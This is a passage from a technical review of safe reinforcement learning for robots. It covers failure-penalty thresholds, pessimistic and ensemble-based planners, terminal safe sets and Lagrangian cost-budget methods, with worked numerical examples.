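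(The derivation is one step short. The unsafe action leads into the irrecoverable state, and only then do the $H^*$ steps begin, so the exponent should strictly be $H^*+1$. For $H^*=10$ that raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.117.)

The formula is conservative, since few tasks give the maximum reward on every unsafe path and the minimum on every safe one. The penalty also depends on the reward function as much as on the danger. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, the threshold for $H^*=10$ becomes 1.106, because the unsafe state has to be worse than receiving the minimum reward at every step.

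In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied the same question more generally. They proved that in a deterministic system where failure follows within a bounded time, some finite penalty is always enough, and any larger one gives the same optimal behaviour. They also found the exponential growth shown in the table, which is worst when the agent discounts the future heavily relative to the time failure takes.

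In a simulated satellite task, the penalty needed depended on the reward. The satellite failed if it crashed or drifted out of radio range. When it was rewarded only for resting at its target position, any failure penalty above zero was enough. When it received 1 point for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because it could collect the reward even while moving too fast to avoid failure. An engineer can therefore reduce the penalty needed by not rewarding states from which failure is unavoidable, or by penalising an earlier sign of failure.

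### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

The argument so far uses the true dynamics, which the agent doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues therefore consider a model that outputs a set $\widehat T(s,a)$ of possible next states. They call it calibrated if the set always contains the true next state, which is stricter than containing it as often as the model states. They then define the "Bellmin" operator, which updates a Q function as follows:

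$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\tilde r(s,a)+\min_{s'\in\widehat T(s,a)}\gamma V(s').$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included, and $V(s')$ is the Q value of the best action in $s'$. The usual update for an optimal policy has the same form without the minimum. The Bellmin operator uses the value of the worst next state in the set, given the best action from there.

Each application multiplies the largest difference between any two Q functions by at most $\gamma$, so repeating it converges to the same function $\underline Q^*$ from any starting point. If the model is calibrated, the true next state is one of those the minimum is taken over, so $\underline Q^*$ never exceeds the true value.

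If $C$ is above the threshold, every unsafe action has a true value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, and its pessimistic value is no higher than its true value. The agent takes the action with the highest pessimistic value. It therefore takes a safe action in any state where at least one action has a pessimistic value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, which proves the safety theorem.

The theorem depends heavily on this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition requires an action that scores at least zero even if the worst plausible outcome happens at every step. Far from the data, the set of plausible outcomes must be wide to be sure of including the true one, and a wide set will often include an unsafe outcome too. Every action may then score below zero, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Thomas and colleagues think it plausible that the condition holds for states already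 in the replay buffer. That would protect the agent in those states, but an agent that is still learning has to visit new ones.

### The algorithm in practice

Thomas and colleagues built SMBPO on MBPO, a model-based algorithm that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts and has no safety component. At each imagined step, SMBPO picks a random member of its ensemble to predict the next state. If the predicted state is a violation, SMBPO assigns it the value $-C/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the Q network's estimate. The Q function and the policy are trained on batches of 10% real steps and 90% imagined ones.

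After each episode, the algorithm recalculates $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards so far. Since $H^*$ is unknown, the algorithm uses the designer's choice of rollout length instead. For the car, guessing 10 instead of 25 would make the rollouts too short and also reduce the penalty from 0.286 to 0.106.

SMBPO's largest departure from the theory is training its Q function on the ensemble average instead of the minimum, a change that matters most when the models disagree. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and discouraged exploration.

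Suppose a robot can turn back or drive on. All five models in an ensemble value turning back at 20 points. Four predict that driving on leads to a state worth 40, and one predicts a crash. With $C=0.3$, which is enough for $H^*=25$, the crash is worth −30. A pessimistic robot uses the lowest value for driving on, so it turns back. SMBPO uses the average, $(4\times40-30)/5=26$, so it would drive on. To prevent that, $C$ would have to exceed 0.6, and it would have to be higher still if only one model in ten predicted the crash. The formula for $C$ gives too small a penalty here because it assumes that an unsafe path is certain to lead to a violation, while the average gives the crash a weight of only one fifth.

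Restoring the minimum would not fully restore the guarantee either. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the ensemble's mean predictions as the set, but with continuous states, these few predictions will almost never include the exact next state. SMBPO keeps one form of pessimism by training two Q networks and using the lower estimate. This protects against inflated values, but not against a collision that no model predicts.

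The policy's training method can also leave some risk of unsafe actions. MBPO uses soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions, weighted by a parameter called the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that with such a bonus, no finite penalty makes the policy exactly safe. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature, so every action has some chance of being chosen. With two actions worth 20 and −30 and a temperature of 10, the policy takes the bad one about 0.7% of the time. Cutting that to one in a million would require the values to differ by about 138 instead of 50.

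A large enough penalty can make that probability as small as the designer likes, but a higher temperature requires a larger penalty. A large enough penalty also makes the policy's most probable action safe, so an engineer can switch off the randomness after training. The bonus also improves safety, because it favours states with many safe options and so keeps the agent away from edges. When Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a failure penalty of 500, higher temperatures made it better at withstanding random disturbances to its actions, but also slower, and in some cases it learned just to stand still.

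### Results on four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The Hopper, the Ant and the Humanoid must not fall over, and the Cheetah must not touch the ground with its head. The robots receive reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for large actions, and a violation ends the episode. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus for staying upright that three of these tasks normally include, because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

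They compared SMBPO with six alternatives, running each algorithm with five random seeds. Two were versions of MBPO, one with $C=0$ and one with the upright bonus restored. The other four were model-free:

- Recovery RL switches to a separate recovery policy when a learned critic predicts danger.
- Lagrangian relaxation adjusts the weight on risk during training.
- SQRL does the same and also rejects actions that its critic rates as too risky.
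- RCPO subtracts a penalty based on a safety critic from the reward.

SMBPO earned similar or better rewards than the model-free methods, with far fewer violations. Plain MBPO needed about as little real data as SMBPO but had more violations. Rollouts of 10 steps worked slightly better than rollouts of 5.

The comparison with plain MBPO is the most informative, because only the penalty differs. The comparison with the model-free methods reflects both the penalty and the use of a model. It may also slightly favour SMBPO, since Thomas and colleagues tuned two safety settings for Recovery RL and then reused them for the other three. The tasks also suit SMBPO, because a robot that has lost its balance usually falls soon afterwards. In the experiments SMBPO reduced violations but did not eliminate them, whereas the theorem guarantees zero violations. SMBPO needs less real data but more computation,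 with a single run taking up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

Thomas and colleagues also fixed $C$ by hand at several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward. In theory, raising $C$ beyond the threshold leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Here it worked more like a dial between caution and speed, which is what one would expect if the models often disagree and the algorithm averages over them. (Nobody measured $H^*$ for these robots, so it is unclear which of the values were above the threshold.)

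### When outcomes are random

The theory above assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a slippery floor, almost every action has some chance of ending in a collision, so a strict definition of "safe" may leave the robot nothing to do. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for random outcomes but do not test it. An action is $p$-irrecoverable if the chance of an eventual violation is at least $p$ even with the best behaviour afterwards. They assume that after such an action a violation follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does. The main condition on the penalty becomes

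$$C>\frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H)-(1-p)r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H-p}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 1.24 if safe actions carry a violation risk below 1% and every other action leads to a violation within ten steps at least half the time. This is about twelve times the value needed when the dynamics are deterministic.

However, the sketch has a flaw: the denominator is positive only if $q$ is larger than $p$, but the appendix states that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so no positive penalty satisfies the condition. The derivation works if we assume that every action is either nearly harmless or very dangerous. That may be reasonable for a robot near a cliff, but it is hard to believe for a car in traffic, where risk rises gradually with speed.

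Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, drop the fixed tolerance and look for the smallest penalty that makes the agent minimise its chance of harm, whatever that minimum is. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, without discounting. The reward for entering an unsafe state has to be below

$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

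The diameter $D$ is the longest average time to finish among policies that eventually finish. The controllability $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. A smaller $\kappa$ requires a larger penalty to influence the agent's choices, because those choices have less effect on safety. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and $D=20$, the threshold is −20 in a deterministic world and −200 when $\kappa=0.1$.

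Calculating $D$ and $\kappa$ exactly would mean examining every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training from the range of the agent's value estimates. In their tests in a small grid with lava, where a quarter of moves go astray, too small a penalty left the agent unsafe and too large a penalty slowed its learning, so the smallest sufficient penalty is desirable.

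Fixed penalties work less well when the rules permit some harm. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example where the agent can either wait for no reward or take a rewarded action that ends in failure, and the permitted risk lets it take that action one time in ten. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so the penalty doesn't steer the agent towards one in ten. This is a strong argument against using a fixed penalty to meet a limit that allows some harm.

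Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning. They show that in some problems no penalty weight gives the right solution. They also argue that lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can look like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is visible to everyone. SMBPO avoids part of this criticism because its limit is zero and its penalty comes from a formula, though the designer still has to guess $H^*$. For nonzero limits, an algorithm can adjust the weight on cost during training. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead adjusts a safety margin by raising the predicted cost where the model is uncertain and using feedback from the real environment to tune the size of the increase.

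### What later methods kept and replaced

Later work has adapted the formula to other settings. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) keeps $H^*$ and the condition on $C$ but replaces the dynamics model with a safety critic trained to estimate the chance of future failure. The method shrinks positive rewards as that estimate rises. The paper reports considerably fewer violations than six other model-free methods across seven simulated robot tasks, but without a model, the critic has to learn from real violations. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses the same argument to work out how low the estimated value of an unsafe action has to be when an agent learns only from stored data.

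*When to Ask for Help* (2022) applies the penalty framework to robots that can enter states they cannot leave without human help. It penalises the step into such a state immediately, with a reward just below the minimum, $R_{\min}-\epsilon$. This matches Thomas and colleagues' formula for $H^*=0$, where the condition reduces to $-C<r_{\min}$. The penalty no longer has to grow exponentially with $H^*$, but the system must now recognise irreversible states, whereas SMBPO relies on the Q function to identify them.

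Other recent work avoids a fixed penalty. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives later rewards less weight after the agent passes through states that violate the constraint. After a million steps, its two algorithms had cut safety costs substantially in most of eight Safety-Gymnasium environments, but no tested algorithm met the cost limit in CarButton or PointGoal. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed penalties of 1 and 1,000 points per violation as baselines. This thousandfold range suggests that choosing a penalty is still largely guesswork when the time to failure is unknown.

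Vignola and colleagues use a more practical form of the pessimism that SMBPO dropped. They draw a finite number of models from those consistent with the data and require the policy to keep expected cost within budget in every one. In the earlier example, a single model's prediction of a crash could then rule out the plan, even though the other models predict none. Their proof can require a very large number of sampled models, but they report that far fewer were enough in practice. They also assume enough prior knowledge to identify at least one safe policy before learning starts, whereas SMBPO begins with random actions.

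*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* keeps the imagined rollouts and a fixed penalty but uses them to train a safety filter, separately from the policy that does the task. The filter receives 1 point for each step that is both safe and well understood by the model. If a step is unsafe or too uncertain, the filter receives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ points and the rollout ends. Because the filter receives no reward for progress on the task, no task reward can outweigh the penalty. On a cart-pole and a simulated two-legged walker, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods, with similar or better performance. It needs some initial data from the real system.

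## Choosing each action with a planner that rejects unsafe trajectories

A penalty affects behaviour only through training, and SMBPO can still choose a path on which one of its models predicts a crash. A planner applies the safety rule to each decision instead. Before every move, it discards the candidate action sequences that its model predicts are too unsafe, then carries out the first action of the best one left. Control engineers call this cycle of planning, acting and replanning model predictive control. Because each plan starts from a real state, prediction errors can build up within a plan but not over a whole episode.

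A 15-step plan for a robot with two driven wheels consists of 30 numbers, which is too many to try every combination. Most of the planners described here use the cross-entropy method, which keeps a bell curve (a mean and a spread) for each number. In each round it samples several hundred plans from these curves, scores them, and refits the curves to the best few, called the elites. After some rounds the samples cluster around good plans.

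### Safe plans first, then reward

*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) adds a cost limit to this search by changing how it picks the elites. If too few candidates meet the limit, the elites are those with the least cost, whatever their reward, so the search moves towards safety first. Once a large enough share meets the limit, the elites are the safe candidates with the most reward.

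Suppose a hazard lies straight ahead of the robot, the limit is zero unsafe steps, and the search keeps two elites out of six plans. The table lists each plan's first steering action, from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), its predicted reward, and its predicted number of unsafe steps on an open floor and on a crowded one.

| Plan | First action | Reward | Cost, open floor | Cost, crowded floor |
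|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | −0.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | −0.5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| D | −0.7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| E | −0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

On the open floor, C, D and E are safe, which is enough for the search to choose among safe plans by reward. C and D have the most reward, so they become the elites and the mean first action moves to −0.6. A search that ignored cost would keep A and B, and their mean of −0.1 would send the robot almost straight towards the hazard. On the crowded floor, only E is safe, so the search ranks all six plans by cost. It keeps E and D, even though D contains an unsafe step, and the mean moves to −0.8. The next round samples around −0.8, where more of the plans should be safe.

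The bell curve's weakness is that it has only one peak. If one elite passes a pillar on the left at −0.5 and another passes it on the right at 0.5, their mean is 0, which leads straight into the pillar. Later rounds discard most plans near the middle and can settle on one side, but only if the search runs for long enough.

In the original method, Wen and Topcu searched over whole policies, running each one in simulation to measure its reward and cost. In all their experiments, the search found policies within the cost limit, even when it started from policies that exceeded it. Later researchers applied the same selection rule to action sequences simulated with a learned model, as in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

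### Letting the most pessimistic model decide

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, planned with an ensemble of four or five networks. They average the predicted reward over the ensemble, but for cost they take the worst prediction at each step:

$$c(\mathbf{a})=\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\,\max_{b}\,c(s^{b}_{t+1}).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the action sequence, $s^{b}_{t+1}$ is the state that network $b$ predicts, and $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The planner treats a sequence as unsafe if even one network predicts a crash, so in the earlier example with five models it would turn the robot back.

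They also changed the selection rule so that one safe sequence is enough to refit the curves. The planner normally keeps 12 elites out of 500 samples, but if only four are safe, it refits the curves to those four. Unsafe sequences then can't pull the mean towards them, but the search may stop too early. On the crowded floor above, E would be the only elite, so the curves would have no spread and the search would end.

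The discount $\beta$ is 0.4, which is very low, but it matters only when every sampled sequence contains a violation. A violation at the next step then counts as 1, and one five steps later as about 0.01, so the planner picks a sequence that postpones the violation. This leaves more time for later searches to find a sequence without one, if it exists.

In the first 10,000 training steps on the level 1 goal task, this planner committed 16 violations with the Point robot and 7 with the Car, compared with 184 and 104 for a cross-entropy planner that used the same models but subtracted a penalty for violations. On level 2, it committed 231 with the Point and 96 with the Car, compared with 746 and 578. These are averages of only three runs, but the gap is large, and it comes from the filter because the two planners have no other important differences. With a large enough penalty, they would keep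 the same elites whenever at least 12 samples were safe. The filter should therefore matter most near hazards, where safe samples are scarce.

The planner also needed much less real data. On the easiest task it converged after about 10,000 real steps, half of them random, while a model-free method with a Lagrange multiplier needed 4 million. The paper gives the ratio as 40, but these figures give 400. Liu and colleagues made the model easier to learn by replacing the lidar readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects. They also accept that violations early in training are inevitable, since the planner has to learn both the dynamics and the cost from data.

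### From a 15-step window to a whole episode

A rule of zero predicted violations needs no budget. When a designer does set one, it usually covers a whole episode, while the plan covers only a few steps. SafeDreamer's online planner, which Huang and colleagues built on the constrained cross-entropy method, scales the predicted cost up. It divides the cost of the window by the number of steps in the window and multiplies by the length of the episode:

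$$\text{projected cost}=\frac{L}{H}\times(\text{predicted cost over } H \text{ steps}).$$

A predicted cost of 0.3 over 15 steps scales to $0.3\times 1000/15=20$ over an episode of 1,000 steps, so the planner rejects the plan if the budget is 2. Under that budget, a plan's predicted cost can be at most 0.03, and a single certain violation scales to 67. In practice, the planner rejects any plan with a noticeable chance of harm. It also needs a very accurate cost predictor, since the budget allows only 0.002 per step.

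The projection assumes that the rest of the episode will be as dangerous as the next 15 steps. If a plan takes the robot past one hazard and then across an empty floor, the planner scores it as if the hazards continued for the whole episode. A plan that avoids hazards for 15 steps has a projected cost of zero, even if it ends just short of a cluster of them. Huang and colleagues chose this estimate to avoid relying on the cost critic, which can be wrong. In a second version, the planner also subtracts the critic's estimate of long-term cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, when it ranks the plans that pass. That version was more cautious on the crowded level 2 goal task.

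The planner samples 500 sequences in each of six rounds. When the inputs are sensor readings rather than images, it adds 25 sequences from a policy trained only for reward, to give the search some useful starting plans. At the end it draws a new sequence from the final bell curves and executes its first action, so the robot may take an action that the planner never checked. The planner of Liu and colleagues avoids this by executing the best elite. The difference is slight if the curves have become narrow, but if they still cover paths on both sides of a pillar, the new sequence could cause a collision.

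### Traps beyond the horizon

Even a perfect model would not make these planners safe. The car in the previous section, travelling at 20 m/s with a 10-step horizon, could no longer stop by the time its planner predicted a collision. Every plan it had accepted until then was free of collisions for 10 steps, and the planner selected fast plans because they earn more reward.

Huang and colleagues gave a constrained cross-entropy planner the true simulator instead of a learned model and tested it on a task that involved pressing buttons among moving obstacles. With a horizon of 15 steps, the planner still struggled to stay safe. They blame the lack of a cost critic, which could have estimated the danger beyond the fifteenth step. That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the missing cost critic. The planner also lacked a reward critic, and because simulation is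 slow, it compared only 150 action sequences per round instead of 500. The basic version of SafeDreamer's planner doesn't use its cost critic to choose between plans, so the missing cost critic may be only part of the reason.

Once a robot is in a trap, the planner falls back on choosing the smallest violation. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) simulated a body with momentum that starts 1.6 units from a forbidden disc, and gave the planner the exact dynamics. At a speed of 1.4, the body needs 0.82 units to stop, and the planner steered it around the disc. At 2.0 it needs 1.67 units, slightly more than it has, and it cut into the disc. At 3.0 it went much deeper. No sequence of actions could have kept it out. The same planner never had this problem with a body that it could stop instantly.

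### Plans that end somewhere safe

Control theory's classical remedy for short planning horizons is to require every plan to end in a state from which the system can stay safe for ever. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) combined this requirement with a learned model. Before planning, an engineer supplies a terminal safe set and a simple backup controller that keeps the system inside it. For a car, the set could be the states in which it is moving slowly near the centre of the lane.

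1. The planner accepts a plan only if every predicted state obeys the safety rules and the last one lies in the safe set.
2. The system carries out the first action.
3. The planner looks for a new plan that meets the same conditions.
4. If it finds none, the system follows the rest of the old plan into the safe set, where the backup controller takes over.

Finding an acceptable plan now therefore guarantees that a safe course of action exists at the next step, and so on indefinitely. This property, called recursive feasibility, keeps the agent out of states with no safe action, because the planner accepts an action only if it has found a way to return to safety afterwards.

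Requiring each plan to end in a safe set makes behaviour slower or more cautious. Suppose the safe set for the car is standing still, and the horizon is 10 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the first action holds the speed steady, nine steps of braking remain. Each reduces the speed by 0.8 m/s, so the car can cruise at no more than 7.2 m/s. It can always stop for the pedestrian, but its journey takes almost three times as long as at 20 m/s. The planner would need a horizon of 26 steps for the car to cruise at 20 m/s.

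With a learned model, the way back to the safe set has to work for every plausible version of the dynamics. Koller and colleagues use a Gaussian process to predict an ellipsoid of states at each step instead of a single state. Each ellipsoid has to contain every state the system could reach from the previous one. To compute the next ellipsoid, they propagate the current one through a linear approximation of a known prior model, then enlarge the result to cover the Gaussian process's uncertainty and the approximation error. A plan passes if all its ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last fits inside the safe set. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an extended version of the work, proves that the real trajectory stays inside the ellipsoids with high probability, provided they all lie within the permitted states.

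With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never violates the constraints, which is a much stronger guarantee than a budget on average cost. But the guarantee requires a known bound on how complicated the error in the prior model can be. The ellipsoids also grow with every step, so a long plan may fail the test even when it is harmless. Koller and colleagues concede that a suitable safe set and backup controller are difficult to find for general systems. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

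A cost critic serves a similar purpose but does not provide the guarantee. It has to learn from examples of harm, but it can work from camera images and does not need an engineer to define a safe set. For a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles, the stationary states form an obvious safe set, and ignoring it seems wasteful. Among moving obstacles, even a stationary robot can be hit, which is one reason the button task is so hard.

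### When rejecting unsafe plans means never arriving

A planner that prioritises safety may fail to complete its task. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues built a navigation task in which a lane leads to the goal but runs through a forbidden disc, so the agent has to leave the lane or enter the disc to reach the goal. The constrained cross-entropy method did neither in any of its 40 runs, and it never reached the goal.

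Their alternative, TierCEM, lets the designer rank the constraints and treats progress towards the goal as one of them. It filters the sampled plans by each constraint in order of importance. If none of the remaining plans satisfies a constraint, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least. With progress ranked first, it reached the goal in all 40 runs and violated only the lower-ranked of the two spatial constraints.

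The benefit was less clear when the planner used a learned world model to push a block with a robot. The constrained method left the block 105 pixels from its target on average, and the robot spent 0.4% of the time in the forbidden zone. TierCEM, with that zone ranked above the lane, got the block to within 58 pixels, but the robot spent 10.4% of the time in the zone. That may be a good trade if the zone is a patch of wet floor, but if it contains a person, the robot should stall, and progress should not rank first.

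The same experiments suggest that some modelling errors make a planner too cautious, while others make it unsafe. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues added random noise to the predicted distances from hazards, the agent became so cautious that it never reached the goal, probably because the planner scores a plan by its worst step and noise makes that step look worse. When they gave the planner exact distances but dynamics with a large error in speed, the agent reached the goal but broke the rules in three out of five runs.

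### Planning or a trained policy

The main objection to planning is the amount of computation it takes. SafeDreamer's planner simulates 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds, or 45,000 model steps per decision, whereas a trained policy needs only a pass through its networks. A graphics processor can run the sequences in parallel, but each step depends on the one before it and each round depends on the previous round's elites, so 90 model steps must still run one after another. The race car in Vignola and colleagues' experiments needs 60 decisions a second, so each of those steps would have to take less than 0.19 milliseconds.

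A planner can save time by searching more efficiently or by planning less often. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.7 to 22 by correlating successive actions and adding memory to the search. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, let the agent continue with an old plan as long as, for example, its latest prediction error was no larger than usual for a fresh plan. This cut computation by 20% to 80% while keeping the reward acceptable. They did not measure safety, however. An agent that follows an old plan may notice an approaching obstacle only after a prediction has failed, so planning less often is easier to justify where nothing else moves.

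Planning has an advantage when things move. On the button task with moving obstacles, SafeDreamer's planner earned more reward than the version that acts through a trained policy, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the planner could predict changes in the scene as they happened. The trained policy did better at pushing a box, where the best technique is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The planner struggled to find this manoeuvre, perhaps because so few of its short random sequences came near it, whereas training gives a policy many attempts to discover and refine it. Each result comes from a single task and the explanations are guesses, but they fit how the two methods work.

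Recent work reduces the computation needed for planning by learning how to search. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network, RP1, to improve a plan step by step. RP1 starts with a plan of zeros and predicts the outcome. A critic then estimates how far the final state is from the goal, and how that estimate would change with each action. The network uses this information to compute a correction to the whole plan, and the process repeats. RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision, against 9,000 for the cross-entropy method, and it matched or exceeded the success rate of existing planners in most of their tests. A single decision was 13 times faster, and planning was 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one graphics processor.

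This speed would make planning practical on many more robots, but RP1's training encourages model exploitation. In a task where a robot arm picks up a cube, the world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper after a missed grasp, and RP1 produced plans that relied on this error. Sommer and Schilling collected real attempts, including failures, and retrained both the world model and the planner on them. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another, but the problem did not disappear. RP1 also needs retraining for every new world model.

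RP1 refines a single plan, so it has no pool of candidates from which to discard the unsafe ones. Nobody has yet shown that such a planner can respect a safety limit, and Sommer and Schilling did not test this. A designer could have an ensemble of models check the finished plan and make the robot brake if any model predicts a violation. With five models, the check would add only five rollouts, but the robot would need to be able to stop in time.

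## Keeping to a cost budget when training inside a world model

A trained policy acts without first comparing plans, so it has to learn to avoid harm entirely during training. A fixed penalty can't hold a policy to a budget that allows some harm, so most algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that is adjusted during training. The technique is much older than deep learning and needs no model. Using it inside a world model adds a difficulty, because the weight may be adjusted according to the cost the model predicts instead of the cost the robot incurs.

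### A price that adjusts itself

If $J_R(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $b$ the budget, the constrained problem is equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, increasing the multiplier $\lambda$ lowers this expression without limit, so no such policy can be the solution. If a policy is within the budget, the expression is smallest at $\lambda=0$, leaving only the reward.

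Taken literally, the rule makes the price jump between extremes. In a comparison of multiplier methods, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang". Practical algorithms instead move the price a little after each measurement of cost, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-b)\big).$$

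Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the penalty per unsafe step, $\lambda$, starts at 0.5. The robot can take a shortcut across a hazard, which earns 5 extra points of reward but adds 5 unsafe steps. The shortcut is therefore worth $5-5\lambda$ after the penalty.

| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | New price $\lambda$ | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
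| Start | – | – | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 65 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 1.10 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | −15 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

After the second update, the penalty outweighs the benefit of the shortcut, but after the third it no longer does. If all goes well, the penalty weight ends up close to 1, and the robot takes the shortcut just often enough to use up its cost budget. The method's main advantage over a fixed penalty is that nobody has to know the right weight in advance.

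The designer still has to choose a step size for updating the penalty weight, and the right size depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, the weight would have to settle at 10 instead of 1, and it would take ten times as long to get there with the same step size.

### Why the price lags behind the cost

In the table, cost is highest at the first update, but the penalty weight is highest at the second. The weight is a running total of past excess cost, so it keeps rising until cost is back within budget, even while cost is falling. By then the weight is too high, and the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The weight then falls until cost exceeds the budget again.

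In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised overshoot in Lagrangian methods as a familiar problem in control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to overshoot. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, oscillates a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They saw oscillations or a slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. This matters for safety because a policy that meets the cost budget on average may still exceed it for half of its training.

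A larger step size shrinks the swings, but Stooke and colleagues found that it eventually lowers the reward too, because the multiplier fluctuates too much for the policy to make steady progress on the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma, in which a slow multiplier allows violations and an aggressive one makes the policy too cautious.

Their solution was the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which engineers use in everything from thermostats to aircraft:

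$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,D\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the budget, $I$ is the running total of excesses, which cannot fall below zero, and $D$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, this is the original method. For the costs in the table, with $K_I=K_P=0.01$, $K_D=0$ and a running total that starts at 50, the three multipliers are now 1.30, 1.30 and 0.80. The policy therefore no longer gains from taking the shortcut after the first update, and the multiplier drops as soon as cost is under budget. Because the derivative term responds to any increase in cost, it can raise the multiplier before the policy exceeds its budget.

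In Safety Gym, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept reward high over a wide range of settings. Later tests are less favourable. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), reducing $K_D$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the average cost on a box-pushing task from 35 to 121. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. PID control damps the swings when well tuned, but it has three settings to tune instead of one.

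The augmented Lagrangian takes a different approach and adds a squared term to what the policy pays:

$$\Psi=\lambda\,\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\Delta^2.$$

Each extra unit of cost now adds $\lambda+\mu\Delta$ to the penalty, which is the value the multiplier would reach after its next update with step size $\mu$. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\mu=0.01$ and an excess of 40, the penalty per unit of cost is immediately 0.9. When the policy is so far under budget that $\lambda+\mu\Delta$ would be negative, $\Psi$ becomes a constant and extra cost adds no penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this correction, applying it to a network that sets a separate multiplier for every state. Setting multipliers this way makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can wrongly penalise safe states close to hazards.

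### Predicted cost or real cost

An algorithm that trains inside a world model can update its penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) using either the robot's real cost or the cost the model predicts. If the real cost is 60 per episode, the predicted cost is 20 and the budget is 25, using the real cost would raise the weight by 0.35 at the next update, while using the predicted cost would lower it by 0.05. If the algorithm kept using the predicted cost, the weight would fall to zero while the robot exceeded its budget in every episode.

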